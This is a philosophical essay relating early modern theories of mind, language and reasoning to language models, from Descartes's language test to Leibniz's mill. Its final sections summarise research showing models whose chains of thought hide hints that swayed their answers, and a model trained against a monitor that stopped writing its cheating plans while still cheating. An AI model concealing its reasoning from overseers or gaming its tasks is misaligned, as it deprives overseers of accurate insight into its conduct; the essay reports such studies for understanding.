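This does not show that the model has a mental language in Ockham's sense. Lindsey and his colleagues found that the shared features were connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so an objection like Geach's about Latin applies here. In a 2025 study of two other models, Jannik Brinkmann, Chris Wendler and two colleagues found features for grammatical number, tense and gender that worked across many languages. Ockham would have expected number and tense in a mental language, but he excluded gender because it never affects whether a sentence is true.

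Ockham's mental terms also have to form sentences. Features for John, Mary and loving could all be active both when John loves Mary and when Mary loves John, so a list of active features would not show who loves whom. The model must represent the difference somehow, since it can answer questions about it. But the experiment with "small" involved one adjective and one operation on it, and did not show shared features combining into a subject and a predicate. Spade found the same gap in Ockham, who could say that mental language marks the difference but not how.

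The hardest condition to meet is that mental terms signify naturally. On Ockham's account, a person gets the concept of smallness from encountering small things. A network trained only on text gets its feature for smallness from the word "small" and its equivalents, which signify by convention. The contrast is not complete, because Anthropic reported in 2024 that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in another Claude model responded to photographs of the bridge as well as to its name in several languages. But a smoke alarm responds to smoke, and nobody thinks it has the concept of smoke. In *Summa Logicae*, Book I, Chapter 12, Ockham considers the view that a concept is the act of understanding a thing. If that is right, researchers cannot show that a feature is a mental term by finding what activates it, because they would first have to know that the model understands.

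## Conversation as a test for a mind

The French philosopher René Descartes thought an observer could tell whether a thing understands without looking inside it. He gave two tests for this in Part 5 of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), quoted here from the modernised version on the Early Modern Texts website.

Descartes arrived at his tests through a thought experiment. He imagined that God made a human body out of ordinary matter, with all its organs but no soul, only a fire without light in the heart, like the heat in hay stored wet. He concluded that this body could do everything that people do without thinking. Its heart would beat, its limbs would move, and sights and sounds would leave traces in its memory. He thought that animals were bodies of this kind, so nobody could tell a machine with a monkey's organs and shape from a monkey, but that a machine in human shape could be told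 apart from a person.

### Descartes's two tests

In the language test, the observer talks to the machine. Descartes allows that it might utter words, and even suitable ones. It might ask what a person wants if it is touched in one place, and cry out in pain if it is touched in another. But he cannot conceive of a machine that arranges words in different ways to give an "appropriately meaningful answer" to any remark, which he says even the dullest people can do.

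In the action test, an observer watches what a machine does. The machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it had not acted from understanding. For example, a clock keeps time better than any person, but nobody concludes that it has a better mind.

Descartes's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine does what it does because of the arrangement of its parts.
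2. Each arrangement serves only one kind of occasion.
3. No machine could hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.
4. Reason is a "universal instrument", which serves on occasions of every kind.
5. So whatever acts well on every occasion does so through reason, and not just through the arrangement of its parts.

He gives these reasons for the action test, but the language test needs them too, because each new remark is a new occasion.

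Premise 3 is about what a builder could achieve. In Massey's translation, from the University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, Descartes calls it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough different parts. The phrase described something that involved no contradiction but that nobody could sensibly expect. Descartes knew that craftsmen could make impressive self-moving machines from very few parts, but he expected that none of them would ever make one that could hold a conversation.

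### What counts as speech

Nine years later, in a letter to the Marquess of Newcastle included in his *Correspondence*, Descartes set three conditions for the kind of speech he had in mind. The speaker must use words or other signs, the signs must be relevant to whatever has come up, and they must not express a passion such as hunger or fear.

The last condition excludes the speech of trained animals. If a magpie's mistress has always given it a titbit for saying "hullo" when she comes in, Descartes thinks the word expresses only its wish to eat, even though it is said at the right moment. He deliberately includes the speech of mad people, which is about something even when it does not follow reason. A speaker can therefore pass the test while reasoning badly.

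Descartes's test accepts signs as well as words because some people born deaf cannot speak. They invent signs and teach them to the people they live with, whereas magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not converse. So a lack of speech organs does not explain why animals do not converse. Unlike parrots, deaf people who invent signs also have nobody to copy. Aristotle had judged people born deaf less intelligent than people born blind, but Descartes takes the signs that deaf people invent as clear evidence of thought.

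He also argues that animals have no reason at all. Even the dullest people can talk, he says, so talking must take very little reason. If animals had any reason, the ablest monkey or parrot should talk as well as the dullest child, and none does. He assumes that talking needs only a little general reason. An animal that reasoned fairly well but lacked a separate ability for language would not talk either.

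Descartes was more cautious when he wrote to the English philosopher Henry More in 1649. He called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", but admitted that nobody can prove that animals have no thoughts, because "the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". On this view, passing the test proves that a thing thinks, but a thing that fails might still think, even if that is unlikely.

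Descartes also relies less on the action test in the letters. He tells Newcastle that words and other signs are the only outward actions that can reveal a soul. He still discusses what animals do well, but only to explain it as mechanical, comparing the swallows that arrive each spring to clocks.

### Counting the replies

Descartes gives no figures, but a rough count shows why premise 3 seemed safe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words. That is about the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a machine with a separate part for each string would use up every atom even if each part were a single atom.

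Most of those strings are gibberish, so the count overstates Descartes's case. But if a speaker who wants to make sense has, on average, only ten choices for each word, there are still 10²⁰ possible twenty-word remarks. A builder who stored a billion replies every second would need more than 3,000 years to store a reply to each. Even then, the machine could not deal with "What about the other one?", because the right answer depends on what came before. To cover every pair of successive remarks, the builder would need 10⁴⁰ replies. The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine that stored all its replies, though nobody could build it.

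Arithmetic provides a counterexample to the argument. A table of the products of every pair of 20-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, yet a child who knows the multiplication table up to nine times nine, and how to carry, can work out any of them on paper. A calculating machine can follow the same method. One arrangement of parts can therefore serve for more occasions than anyone could list, so premise 2 is false. Premise 3 no longer matters, because the machine does not need a new arrangement for each occasion.

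In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that a single machine with a fixed structure could carry out every computation that any such machine can. Carchidi's *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025) discusses this result alongside Descartes's problem. Turing's machine is universal only for computation, however, while Descartes wanted an instrument that would serve in every situation in life. Whether Turing's machine could hold a conversation depends on whether apt replies can be computed.

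A language model computes its replies with the same network whatever the user writes. Even 10¹² adjustable numbers would be far too few to store a separate reply to each of 10²⁰ remarks. So a model that replies aptly to whatever its questioners choose to say can't simply be looking up the answers, although it may have memorised replies to some common remarks. Descartes's argument from numbers has become a reason to think that such a machine does more than retrieve what people put into it.

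### Cordemoy on his neighbours

Géraud de Cordemoy, a French follower of Descartes, applied the language test to other people. In *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles* (1668), he proceeds as if he had never been sure that anyone else existed. He sees bodies like his own and asks whether they have souls like his. He assumes that they have none as long as the arrangement of their organs can explain what they do.

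That arrangement can explain why they eat, sleep and move away from the cold. But when a body leaves its food and shelter and runs towards something that will probably destroy it, as a man might run into a burning house, Cordemoy suspects that it has a will.

Other people's words persuade Cordemoy that they have minds. He accepts that an engine could utter words, but he thinks its pipes would open in a settled order, so the same word would always be followed by the same words. The people around him almost never put their words in the same sequence. He thinks a parrot does little better than the engine and imitates people less well than an echo, which at least answers what someone has just said. He takes speaking to mean answering the words one has heard with different words that suit them.

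Suppose he remarks that the bridge is down, and a neighbour answers that the miller has a boat. The neighbour is neither hungry nor frightened, so the answer does not come from the state of his body. It fits the remark and gives Cordemoy an idea that he did not have, about the very thing he had in mind. The two can then go on to discuss what the miller charges. These are Cordemoy's criteria for believing that another body thinks. (In Carchidi's quotation of the passage, the signs have no regard to the bodies' "conversation". The English text has "conservation", meaning their preservation, which fits what Cordemoy says about food and shelter.)

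As a further sign, he notes that he can agree with some of these bodies to give a word a new meaning, and then only those who made the agreement understand him. He thinks nobody could make such an agreement without reason. But a user can agree with a chatbot that "umbrella" will mean "yes" for the rest of a conversation, and the chatbot will usually keep to this. It can also tell a user about the miller's boat.

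A critic may object that developers train a model by rewarding replies that people rate highly, much as the mistress rewards her magpie. Cordemoy's account of how children learn words offers an answer. He says that adults who teach a child the word for a horse try to make the child joyful, because a joyful child attends and remembers better. When the child later says that the horse is lame, the remark does not express that joy. A reward may likewise help a speaker learn words that later express something else.

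Cordemoy does have another reason to treat a model differently. He applies his criteria only to bodies that resemble his own, and sets parrots aside because their shape is so different. He admits "a great inclination" to believe that his neighbours have souls even before he examines what they do. A computer does not look like him, so he would begin with more doubt that it thinks, and the same conversation would leave him less sure than it would with a person.

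### Chomsky's creative aspect

In the 1960s the American linguist Noam Chomsky revived these observations under the name "the creative aspect of language use". In *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*, he describes this as the "unboundedness and freedom from stimulus control" of ordinary speech, and adds that speech is normally appropriate to the situation. "Creative" here covers everyday talk as well as poetry.

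Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains the three features. Speech is unbounded because people can combine a finite stock of words into new sentences without limit. It is free of stimulus control because nothing in the surroundings fixes what a person will say. Someone looking at a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or that an aunt once owned one like it, or nothing at all. A psychologist could attribute each remark to a different property of the chair, but could choose the property only after hearing the remark. Chomsky made this objection in 1959 to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain speech as responses to stimuli.

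Appropriateness is harder to define. Other people recognise an appropriate remark as suitable and might have said something similar themselves, though nothing forced the speaker to make it. All three features have to occur together. A program that picks words by rolling dice has unbounded output that doesn't depend on its surroundings, but the output is nonsense. Descartes's machine that cries out when touched responds appropriately, but it cannot do anything else.

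Chomsky divides Descartes's problem into two parts. The first is how a finite brain can produce sentences without limit, which the theory of computation explains by showing that a rule can apply to its own results, as in "the dog that chased the cat that chased the rat". The second is how people choose the right sentence for the moment, which he thinks remains close to a mystery. He has given up premise 2 for how people make sentences, but not for how they use them. The linguist Mark Baker, whom Carchidi cites, has suggested that judging what is appropriate lies beyond computation, which would explain why nobody had written a program that could do it. That was a reasonable inference in 2007, but language models have since made it much weaker.

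Chomsky also disagrees with Descartes about animals. In a 1966 passage that Carchidi quotes, he describes the capacity for language as specific to humans and unrelated to general intelligence. If so, the silence of even the most capable monkey shows that it lacks this capacity, but little about how well it can reason. A machine's fluency is also weaker evidence of general intelligence on this view, since the machine might have one without the other.

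### Language models and the language test

Current language models meet the language test as Descartes worded it. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, note that such models appear to do what he called "not conceivable". They answer remarks that nobody prepared them for, on almost any subject, and most of their answers are to the point. They also make mistakes, including false claims, but the test does not require a speaker to be right, since mad people pass it, or brilliant, since Descartes took the dullest people as his standard.

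A defender of Descartes could look more closely at the wording of the test, which Massey separates into two formulations. In the first, a machine cannot use words as people do, "in order to declare our thoughts to others". In the second, which he calls the critical one, it cannot respond to the meaning of everything anyone might say to it.

An apt answer doesn't have to express the speaker's own opinion. In an experiment by Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, a language model impersonated each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers and answered a questionnaire on whether science describes the world as it really is. On average, its answers differed from the people's by only a few percent, but it can hardly have been expressing 500 sets of its own opinions.

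Still, an observer can use only the second formulation. To apply the first, the observer would already have to know that the machine had thoughts to declare, which is what the test was supposed to reveal. Descartes thought he could infer the first from the second because he believed that only a thinking thing could reply appropriately to everything.

González (2019), in *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem*, rejects that inference. He argues that understanding a sentence involves first-person awareness of its meaning, and that no set of algorithms amounts to such awareness. He may be right, but then no reply could show that a speaker understands, because an observer cannot access the awareness of either a machine or another person. Descartes wanted a test that would work at least on other people.

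Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that people see minds in text that looks like the product of thought, just as they see faces in clouds. They call this "linguistic pareidolia". It is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a fluent machine, but Descartes relied instead on an argument that no machine could produce such speech, and the second premise of that argument was false.

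According to Descartes, people born deaf invent signs without having learned a language from anyone, whereas a language model learns from an enormous quantity of text that people wrote. This difference in where the ability comes from does not affect the result of the language test, because nearly everyone who passes it learned to speak from other people.

### Paid work and the action test

The action test is whether a machine can act well in whatever circumstances arise. Some evidence comes from AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often judges find an agent's work on real paid freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026),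 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Descartes would have pointed to the other 58.7%, since he held that a machine's failures expose it as a machine. But most people would fail most of these projects too, and an architect who can't animate a cartoon still has a mind. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera mention a reading by Erion on which the action test concerns common sense, meaning tasks that even the most simple-minded adult can do. On that reading, a blunder that no adult would make is much stronger evidence against a mind than a failed architectural drawing.

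The agents' successes count against Descartes's argument more than their failures count against the agents. He thought a machine such as a clock could excel at one task because its parts suited that task, but here a single model attempts every project. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year also does little to support the idea that machines soon run out of arrangements of parts.

The index covers only work that a person can do at a computer, whereas Descartes imagined a machine with a human body, living among people. An agent that designs a kitchen has not had to carry a pan of boiling water through one while avoiding a toddler. Agents therefore have not passed the action test, and a model without a body cannot attempt the physical part of it.

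A model's inability to carry the pan is not evidence that it lacks a mind, because a paralysed person can't carry the pan either. Descartes denied that animals are silent because they lack the organs for speech, since he had seen deaf people find other ways to express their thoughts. By the same standard, he should not conclude that a model has no mind because it has no hands. A model that controlled a robot could take the rest of the test, and repeated failure at things any adult can do would then be serious evidence against it.

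### Whether a model speaks freely

Carchidi denies that language models pass the Cartesian test, as he understands it through Chomsky. His argument is roughly this:

1. Human speech is unbounded, free of stimulus control and appropriate, all at once.
2. A model's input and programming determine how it produces its output.
3. So a model is not free of stimulus control.
4. So a model does not use language as people do.

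He supports premise 2 with three observations. A model that receives an input will produce an output, and that output will be a likely continuation. The model will also not decide to stay silent, change how it works or start a conversation unless someone instructs it to. In his words, models are "impelled to act in certain ways, but never inclined". He does not think silicon makes free speech impossible in principle.

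A language model often gives different answers to the same question because the program picks tokens partly by chance. Carchidi rightly argues that chance is not freedom. He says human speech is neither determined nor random, but nobody has observed this. To check it, a researcher would have to put the same person in exactly the same state twice and see whether the same words came out. Chomsky observed that nobody can predict a remark from the speaker's surroundings, which is compatible with hidden causes in the brain.

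Carchidi considers this possibility and objects that a brain state is not a stimulus, and that calling it one deprives the word of its psychological meaning. That seems correct, but it also applies to machines. His case for premise 2 counts a model's own programming as an internal stimulus. If causes inside the speaker do not count as stimuli, a model's network does not count either, and its only stimulus is the text it receives. That text influences the reply, as a question influences a person's answer, but it seldom allows only one reply. If internal causes do count, people may be under stimulus control too.

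The point about initiative is stronger. People bring up subjects that nobody asked about, which shows that something was on their minds. A model that speaks only when a user writes to it gives no such evidence. In Turing's imitation game, a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. Carchidi makes the same complaint about this game, because the machine has no choice about taking part. Still, a witness under cross-examination may speak only to answer questions, and nobody doubts that the witness has a mind. Descartes asked only for apt replies, so Carchidi has added a requirement to the test.

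It would also be hard to tell whether a machine met Carchidi's requirement. Developers could leave a model running and allow it to write to someone or not. If it wrote, a critic could say that the developers had set it up to do so. Carchidi himself says that the search for creative speech in such machines is "nearly self-defeating" because people prompt and direct them. His requirement may describe something important about people, but it does not give an observer a usable test.

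His other two criticisms, about meaning and purpose, are that a model is unbounded only in the weak sense that it can produce endless strings of words, and that its replies are appropriate only because training has fitted them to what users want. For the first, he cites models from 2024 and earlier that judged grammar inconsistently and made false statements, but this is weak evidence about later models. As for the second, shops train their staff to give customers useful answers, and the staff still mean what they say. Someone who already doubts that a model means anything will find the comparison unfair, but that doubt does not come from the model's training.

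### What passing shows about a soul

Descartes inferred reason from speech by elimination. He argued that the ability to reply aptly to anything must come either from the arrangement of a thing's parts alone or from reason, and he thought he had ruled out the arrangement. He held separately that a rational soul cannot arise from matter, so God must create it and join it to a body. He no longer used "rational soul" in Aristotle's sense, as the form of a living body.

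A machine that passes the language test suggests that Descartes was wrong to rule out an arrangement of parts that could pass it. He could reply that God had joined a soul to this machine, as he supposed God had done with the human body. No conversation could refute that reply, but the machine's answers don't require a soul, because every word comes from calculations that engineers can record.

Passing the language test leaves two possibilities open. Reason may itself be an arrangement of parts, as the French physician La Mettrie held in the following century. Apt speech would then still be a sign of reason, but no longer of a soul. Alternatively, a thing may be able to speak aptly without having reason, and the claim that speech is evidence of a mind would then fail for machines.

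Descartes had another argument for the soul that does not involve speech, so a talking machine would not affect it. In his *Meditations*, as González recounts, he says that he can clearly conceive of his mind without his body, and that God could therefore separate them. Critics answer that being able to conceive of two things separately does not prove that they are separate.

But that argument starts from what Descartes finds in his own mind, so it proves only that he has a soul. He relied on speech as evidence that other people have souls too. Without that evidence, he would have to argue that other people probably think because their bodies and senses are like his. He told More that this was the only argument he could find for thought in animals, and he did not accept it in their case.

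## Reasoning as calculation with signs

Thomas Hobbes, an English critic of Descartes, saw no need for a soul to explain speech. He thought that people, including their minds, consist entirely of matter, and that the phrase "incorporeal substance" is as meaningless as "round quadrangle". That comparison assumes that every substance is a body, which Descartes denied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* finds Hobbes's explicit arguments for materialism rather weak. But a person can accept Hobbes's account of reasoning without accepting those arguments.

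### Names and reckoning

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines reason as "nothing but Reckoning", by which he means adding and subtracting general names and what follows from them. He says logicians add two names to make a statement, and two statements to make a syllogism. From "every man is an animal" and "every animal is a body", we can add "man" to "body" to get "every man is a body". But the same procedure leads from "every man is an animal" and "some animal is a quadruped" to "some man is a quadruped". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes both examples from Hobbes's later *De Corpore*. Hobbes knew the second argument was invalid, but the comparison with addition does not explain why, so he still needed the logicians' rules about which inferences to allow.

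In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of Speech*, Hobbes imagines a man born deaf who has no language. The man compares a triangle with two right angles placed beside it and finds that its three angles together equal the two right angles. If he then sees a triangle of a different shape, he has to start again. A man who has words notices that the result depended only on the figure having straight sides and three angles, not on the lengths of the sides, and that these two features were his only reason for calling it a triangle. He can therefore conclude, without checking each one, that "every triangle hath its three angles equal to two right angles".

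The example does not quite show that the second man needed the word. He made his discovery by noticing which features of the figure mattered, and then used the word "triangle" to record it. Hobbes would answer that there is "nothing in the world universal but names". A mental picture always shows one triangle, with sides of particular lengths, so a man without names has nothing in his mind that could stand for all triangles. This answer works only if thoughts without words are pictures, and each picture stands only for the thing it shows.

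Hobbes's clock is a better example. A man who never learned the order of the number words can nod at each stroke, or say "one, one, one", but he cannot tell what hour it is. To keep count, he needs signs in a fixed order. The signs do not have to be words, since Hobbes supposes that people once counted on their fingers.

Hobbes says that people use words as *marks*, to remind themselves of their earlier thoughts, and as *signs*, to tell others what they think. A shepherd who cuts a notch in a stick for each sheep has made marks, and if his brother knows what the notches are for, they are also signs. The shepherd could also make marks that nobody else can read, or deceive a tax collector by cutting notches for a number of sheep he does not believe he has.

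In the same chapter, Hobbes says the Greeks used one word for speech and reason because they thought there was "no reasoning without speech", not because they thought all speech involved reason. He agrees with them on both points, but he limits the first to general reasoning, which requires names. People can reckon without words about particular things, as when a farmer sees a dark cloud and expects rain. Hobbes also thinks plenty of talk involves no reasoning. Words are "wise men's counters", he writes, but fools treat them as money and value them because Aristotle or Cicero used them. Some people believe they understand a nonsensical doctrine when they are only repeating the words softly to themselves. So Hobbes accepts the identity claim for general reasoning but not for all thought, and on his account speech is weak evidence of reason.

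### Ideas before words

The English philosopher John Locke reversed the order in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), arguing that people first have ideas and then use words to stand for them. Someone who sees the same colour in chalk, snow and milk can consider it apart from everything else about those things, and then name it "whiteness". Locke called this abstraction. On his account, Hobbes's deaf man could have a general idea of a triangle without a word for it.

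Locke had trouble describing that idea, which had to be of a triangle that was neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". The Irish philosopher George Berkeley replied that nobody can form such an idea or needs to. A geometer can use one particular triangle to prove something about all triangles, as long as he mentions nothing peculiar to that one in the proof. This also answers Hobbes, because a man without words could let one drawn triangle stand for all the others.

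Locke thought that animals reason about particular things but do not abstract. Like Descartes, he cited parrots to show that a lack of speech organs does not explain why animals have no language. Parrots can make articulate sounds, but in his view they have no language because they do not use those sounds as signs of ideas. He added that children and adults often say words in the same way, only because they have learned them.

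Yet Locke did not limit the evidence claim to speakers with human bodies. He retells a story about an old parrot in Brazil that supposedly told Prince Maurice of Nassau that it belonged to a Portuguese man and looked after the chickens. Locke did not vouch for the story, but he thought that anyone who heard a parrot converse and reason would call it "a very intelligent rational parrot" and would not take it for a man.

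### Leibniz on thinking without ideas

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz noticed that people can reason well with words without thinking about what they mean. His example, in an essay of 1684, is a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. When he thinks about one, he uses the words for side, equality and the number one thousand without considering their meanings, because he remembers that he knows them and could explain them if he had to. He called such thinking "blind or symbolic" (Ariew and Garber's translation, in *Philosophical Essays*, 1989), and found it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

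Blind thought is useful because nobody can hold every part of a complicated notion in mind at once, but it can hide a contradiction. Leibniz gives the example of "the fastest motion", which seems to make sense. Suppose a wheel turns with the fastest possible motion. If someone lengthens a spoke beyond the rim, its end moves faster than a nail on the rim because it covers a larger circle in the same time. So there is no fastest motion of that kind, and a person who thought they had an idea of it was only using the words.

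Leibniz used this point against Hobbes, whom he had earlier praised for saying that reasoning is computation. Hobbes had argued that truth depends on definitions, which people choose. Leibniz answered that choosing a word does not determine whether the thing it defines is possible. In a dialogue of 1677, he accepted that nobody can do arithmetic without some signs, but said that truth lies in how the signs are related to one another and to things. For example, 47 × 68 = 3,196 is written 3B × 58 = 1A24 in base twelve, with A for ten and B for eleven, but the product is the same number.

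### Settling disputes by calculation

If people can reason blindly and get the right answer, a good enough notation might let them do so on any subject. Leibniz said he had this idea as a boy. He wanted to break every notion down into simple ones, an "alphabet of human thoughts", and assign a number to each. He compared people in an argument to two merchants who each exaggerate what the other owes and never add up the accounts. His notation would let people calculate the answer instead. He thought a few chosen people could finish the work in five years, and the parts on morals and metaphysics in two.

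Leibniz tried the method out in notes of April 1679. He gave each notion a positive number for what it contains and a negative one for what it excludes, and multiplied them to combine notions:

| Notion | Positive number | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 13 | 5 |
| Rational | 8 | 7 |
| Man, defined as a rational animal | 13 × 8 = 104 | 5 × 7 = 35 |

To check whether every man is an animal, a person divides the two numbers for "man" by the corresponding numbers for "animal". Since 104 ÷ 13 and 35 ÷ 5 leave no remainder, the statement is true. A person can also use the numbers to find contradictions. If "rational" had the positive number 10, then "man" would have the numbers 130 and 35. Both are divisible by 5, which would mean that "man" contains something it also excludes.

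Leibniz said he had invented these numbers for the exercise, and he admitted that the true ones would be extremely difficult to find because notions depend so much on one another. A more basic problem is that the calculation shows that men are animals only because he had already defined "man" as a rational animal. If two people disagree about whether a tax is just, they will probably disagree about what number to give "just", and they cannot begin the arithmetic until they have settled that. Al-Sirafi had made much the same objection to Matta in Baghdad when he said that a balance cannot tell gold from lead. The plan has worked better in mathematics, where people agree on the definitions and computer programs now check whole proofs line by line.

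### The mill

In 1714 Leibniz argued that a machine cannot explain perception, by which he meant any state in which one thing represents many others. In his *Monadology*, he asks readers to imagine a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until they can walk into it as into a mill. Inside, they will find only "parts that push one another", and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts.

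Leibniz had designed a calculating machine that multiplied by turning wheels. A visitor inside a giant version of it might similarly see only metal teeth pushing one another. No single wheel multiplies, but the whole machine does, and someone who knew what each wheel stood for could explain how. The visitor to the mill may likewise be failing to see how the parts work together. Leibniz would reply that shapes and motions can explain multiplication but never perception. He may be right, but the visitor's failure to find an explanation does not show that there is none.

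Leibniz has a better argument, based on his views on unity. He holds that a body is a collection, like a flock of sheep, and that it counts as one thing only because someone perceives it as one. A perception brings many things together in a single state. If a single state has to belong to something that is truly one, then a machine cannot perceive, because it is a body and therefore a collection. A materialist will reject the condition that a single state must belong to something truly one.

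Leibniz wanted to reduce reasoning to arithmetic, and he also denied that a machine could perceive. His idea of blind thought makes these views compatible. If a person can follow the rules of his notation correctly without thinking about what the signs mean, then following the rules does not require perceiving that meaning, and a machine can do it without being a mind. People are still needed to analyse the notions, make sure that the definitions contain no contradiction, and understand the result.

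Leibniz also distinguished reason from expectation based on past experience. A dog that has been beaten with a stick runs away when it sees the stick again. He thought people act the same way in three-quarters of what they do, as when they expect the sun to rise because it always has. An astronomer expects the sunrise because of a theory. Both make the same correct prediction, so a listener who heard only "The sun will rise tomorrow" could not tell which kind of thinking produced it.

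### La Mettrie's ape

Julien Offray de La Mettrie thought that matter could do all of this without help. In *L'Homme machine* ("Man a Machine", 1747), he proposed teaching a young ape to speak by the methods that teachers had used with deaf pupils. He would have chosen the ape with the most intelligent face. In a passage quoted by EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, he predicts that the ape would become "a perfect man, a little gentleman". As a reply to Descartes, the argument runs:

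1. An ape consists entirely of matter.
2. An ape that had learned signs would think as people do.
3. So something that consists entirely of matter can think.

Descartes could not dispute premise 1, because he had said that animals are machines. He would have denied premise 2, and La Mettrie had not educated an ape to prove it. La Mettrie's evidence was that apes have bodies very like human ones, and that deaf people who had seemed incapable of speech had learned it. This made the experiment worth trying, but did not show how it would turn out. Failure would not have refuted him either, since the matter in the ape's brain might have been arranged in the wrong way.

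La Mettrie extended the point from apes to machines. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical flute player and duck, and *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* (Gunderson, 1964) notes La Mettrie's suggestion that "another Prometheus" might one day build a mechanical man that talked. In 1750 La Mettrie wrote that nature had "made without thinking a machine which thinks" (quoted in *La Mettrie, Julien Offray de*, Enlightenment and Revolution). If he was right, a maker can produce something that thinks without understanding thought.

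### Multiplying 47 by 68

A language model that works out 47 × 68 in a chain of thought might write:

- 47 × 60 = 2,820
- 47 × 8 = 376
- 2,820 + 376 = 3,196

The network produces each token using a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer before. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is, so the network can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to choose a token. If it answers without first writing these lines, it has to account for the carrying before it writes a single digit. A current model can probably do this with two-digit numbers, as some people can, but longer numbers are much harder.

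After the model writes "2,820", the network starts again from its first layer and can use that number. In a standard network, a result from the last layer can return to the first only in this way. A network with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens can therefore run up to about 5,000 layers in sequence, compared with 100 for an immediate answer.

For some problems, writing out intermediate steps makes a difference in principle. Suppose a conjurer hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups in pairs, thousands of times. A result by Merrill and Sabharwal, cited by Kempt and Lavie, implies that a network that answers at once cannot solve this problem for lists of swaps of every length, given a standard assumption in the theory of computation. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can solve it, because each step requires only the last position and the next swap.

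The written steps are marks in Hobbes's sense. "2,820" helps the model in the same way that number words help a man counting the strokes of a clock, by keeping a result that would otherwise have to be worked out again. People who read a chain of thought usually also take it as a sign of how the model reached its answer, but the steps could help the model calculate without reliably showing this.

### Whether the model uses the steps it writes

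In a 2025 Anthropic study, Lindsey and his colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59 without written steps, one group of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do. That method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

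That explanation was given afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can change a step to check whether the answer depends on it. If someone replaces 2,820 with 2,830 and the model then answers 3,206, it was using the written number. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in 2023 and found that altering steps often changed a model's answer on some tasks but rarely did on others.

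In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the chain of thought gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had influenced it.

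Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that argues plausibly for "yes" both times cannot have reached both answers by comparing the lengths. They reported a rate of such rationalisation of 13% for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it used extended reasoning. The same Claude model had usually failed to mention hints, so a single percentage cannot describe how faithful a model is, because the result depends on what researchers ask it to reveal.

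How far a chain of thought can be trusted also depends on whether the model needs the steps. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so its chain of thought may contribute nothing to the answer. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks that the models could not do without writing out their reasoning. On these tasks, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a second system that read the text. This suggests that the steps in a long multiplication are more trustworthy than the reasons a model gives for a multiple-choice answer.

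Training can make a model's chain of thought less trustworthy. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe penalising a model in training whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a programming task. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing such plans down but still often cheated.

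### What Hobbes and Leibniz would conclude

Hobbes would not object to a machine that reasons, since he thought people were material too. When a model's answer depends on the steps it writes, the model is adding and subtracting with names that people have agreed on, which is very close to what he meant by reason. He would be less impressed by a model that had memorised the answer. He says that someone who takes his conclusions from books, like a householder who adds up his bills without checking how each was calculated, "does not know any thing; but onely beleeveth".

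Hobbes would probably deny that a model trained only on text understands the words. He defines understanding as the conception that speech causes in a hearer, and thinks that all conceptions come originally from the senses. So a model could reckon correctly with the word "triangle" without having any conception of a triangle. He also defines reason as reckoning with names that mark and signify thoughts, so he might have refused to call the model's reckoning reason if it had no thoughts for the names to mark. Applying his views to language models in this way goes beyond anything he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it over-dramatic to say that he launched artificial intelligence, and Leclerc (2002), in *Hobbes et le discours mental*, has reservations about reading him as a modern computational theorist.

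Leibniz would accept the multiplication as valid, because whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on who or what carries it out. He would call it blind thought, but a person who uses the word "chiliagon" blindly can stop and consider what a side is, while a model that explains "side" produces more words. He would want to know whether there was ever an idea behind any of them. Inspecting the network would not settle this for him. Researchers can now record every number in it, much like walking into the mill, but he would say that they had found only more parts pushing one another.

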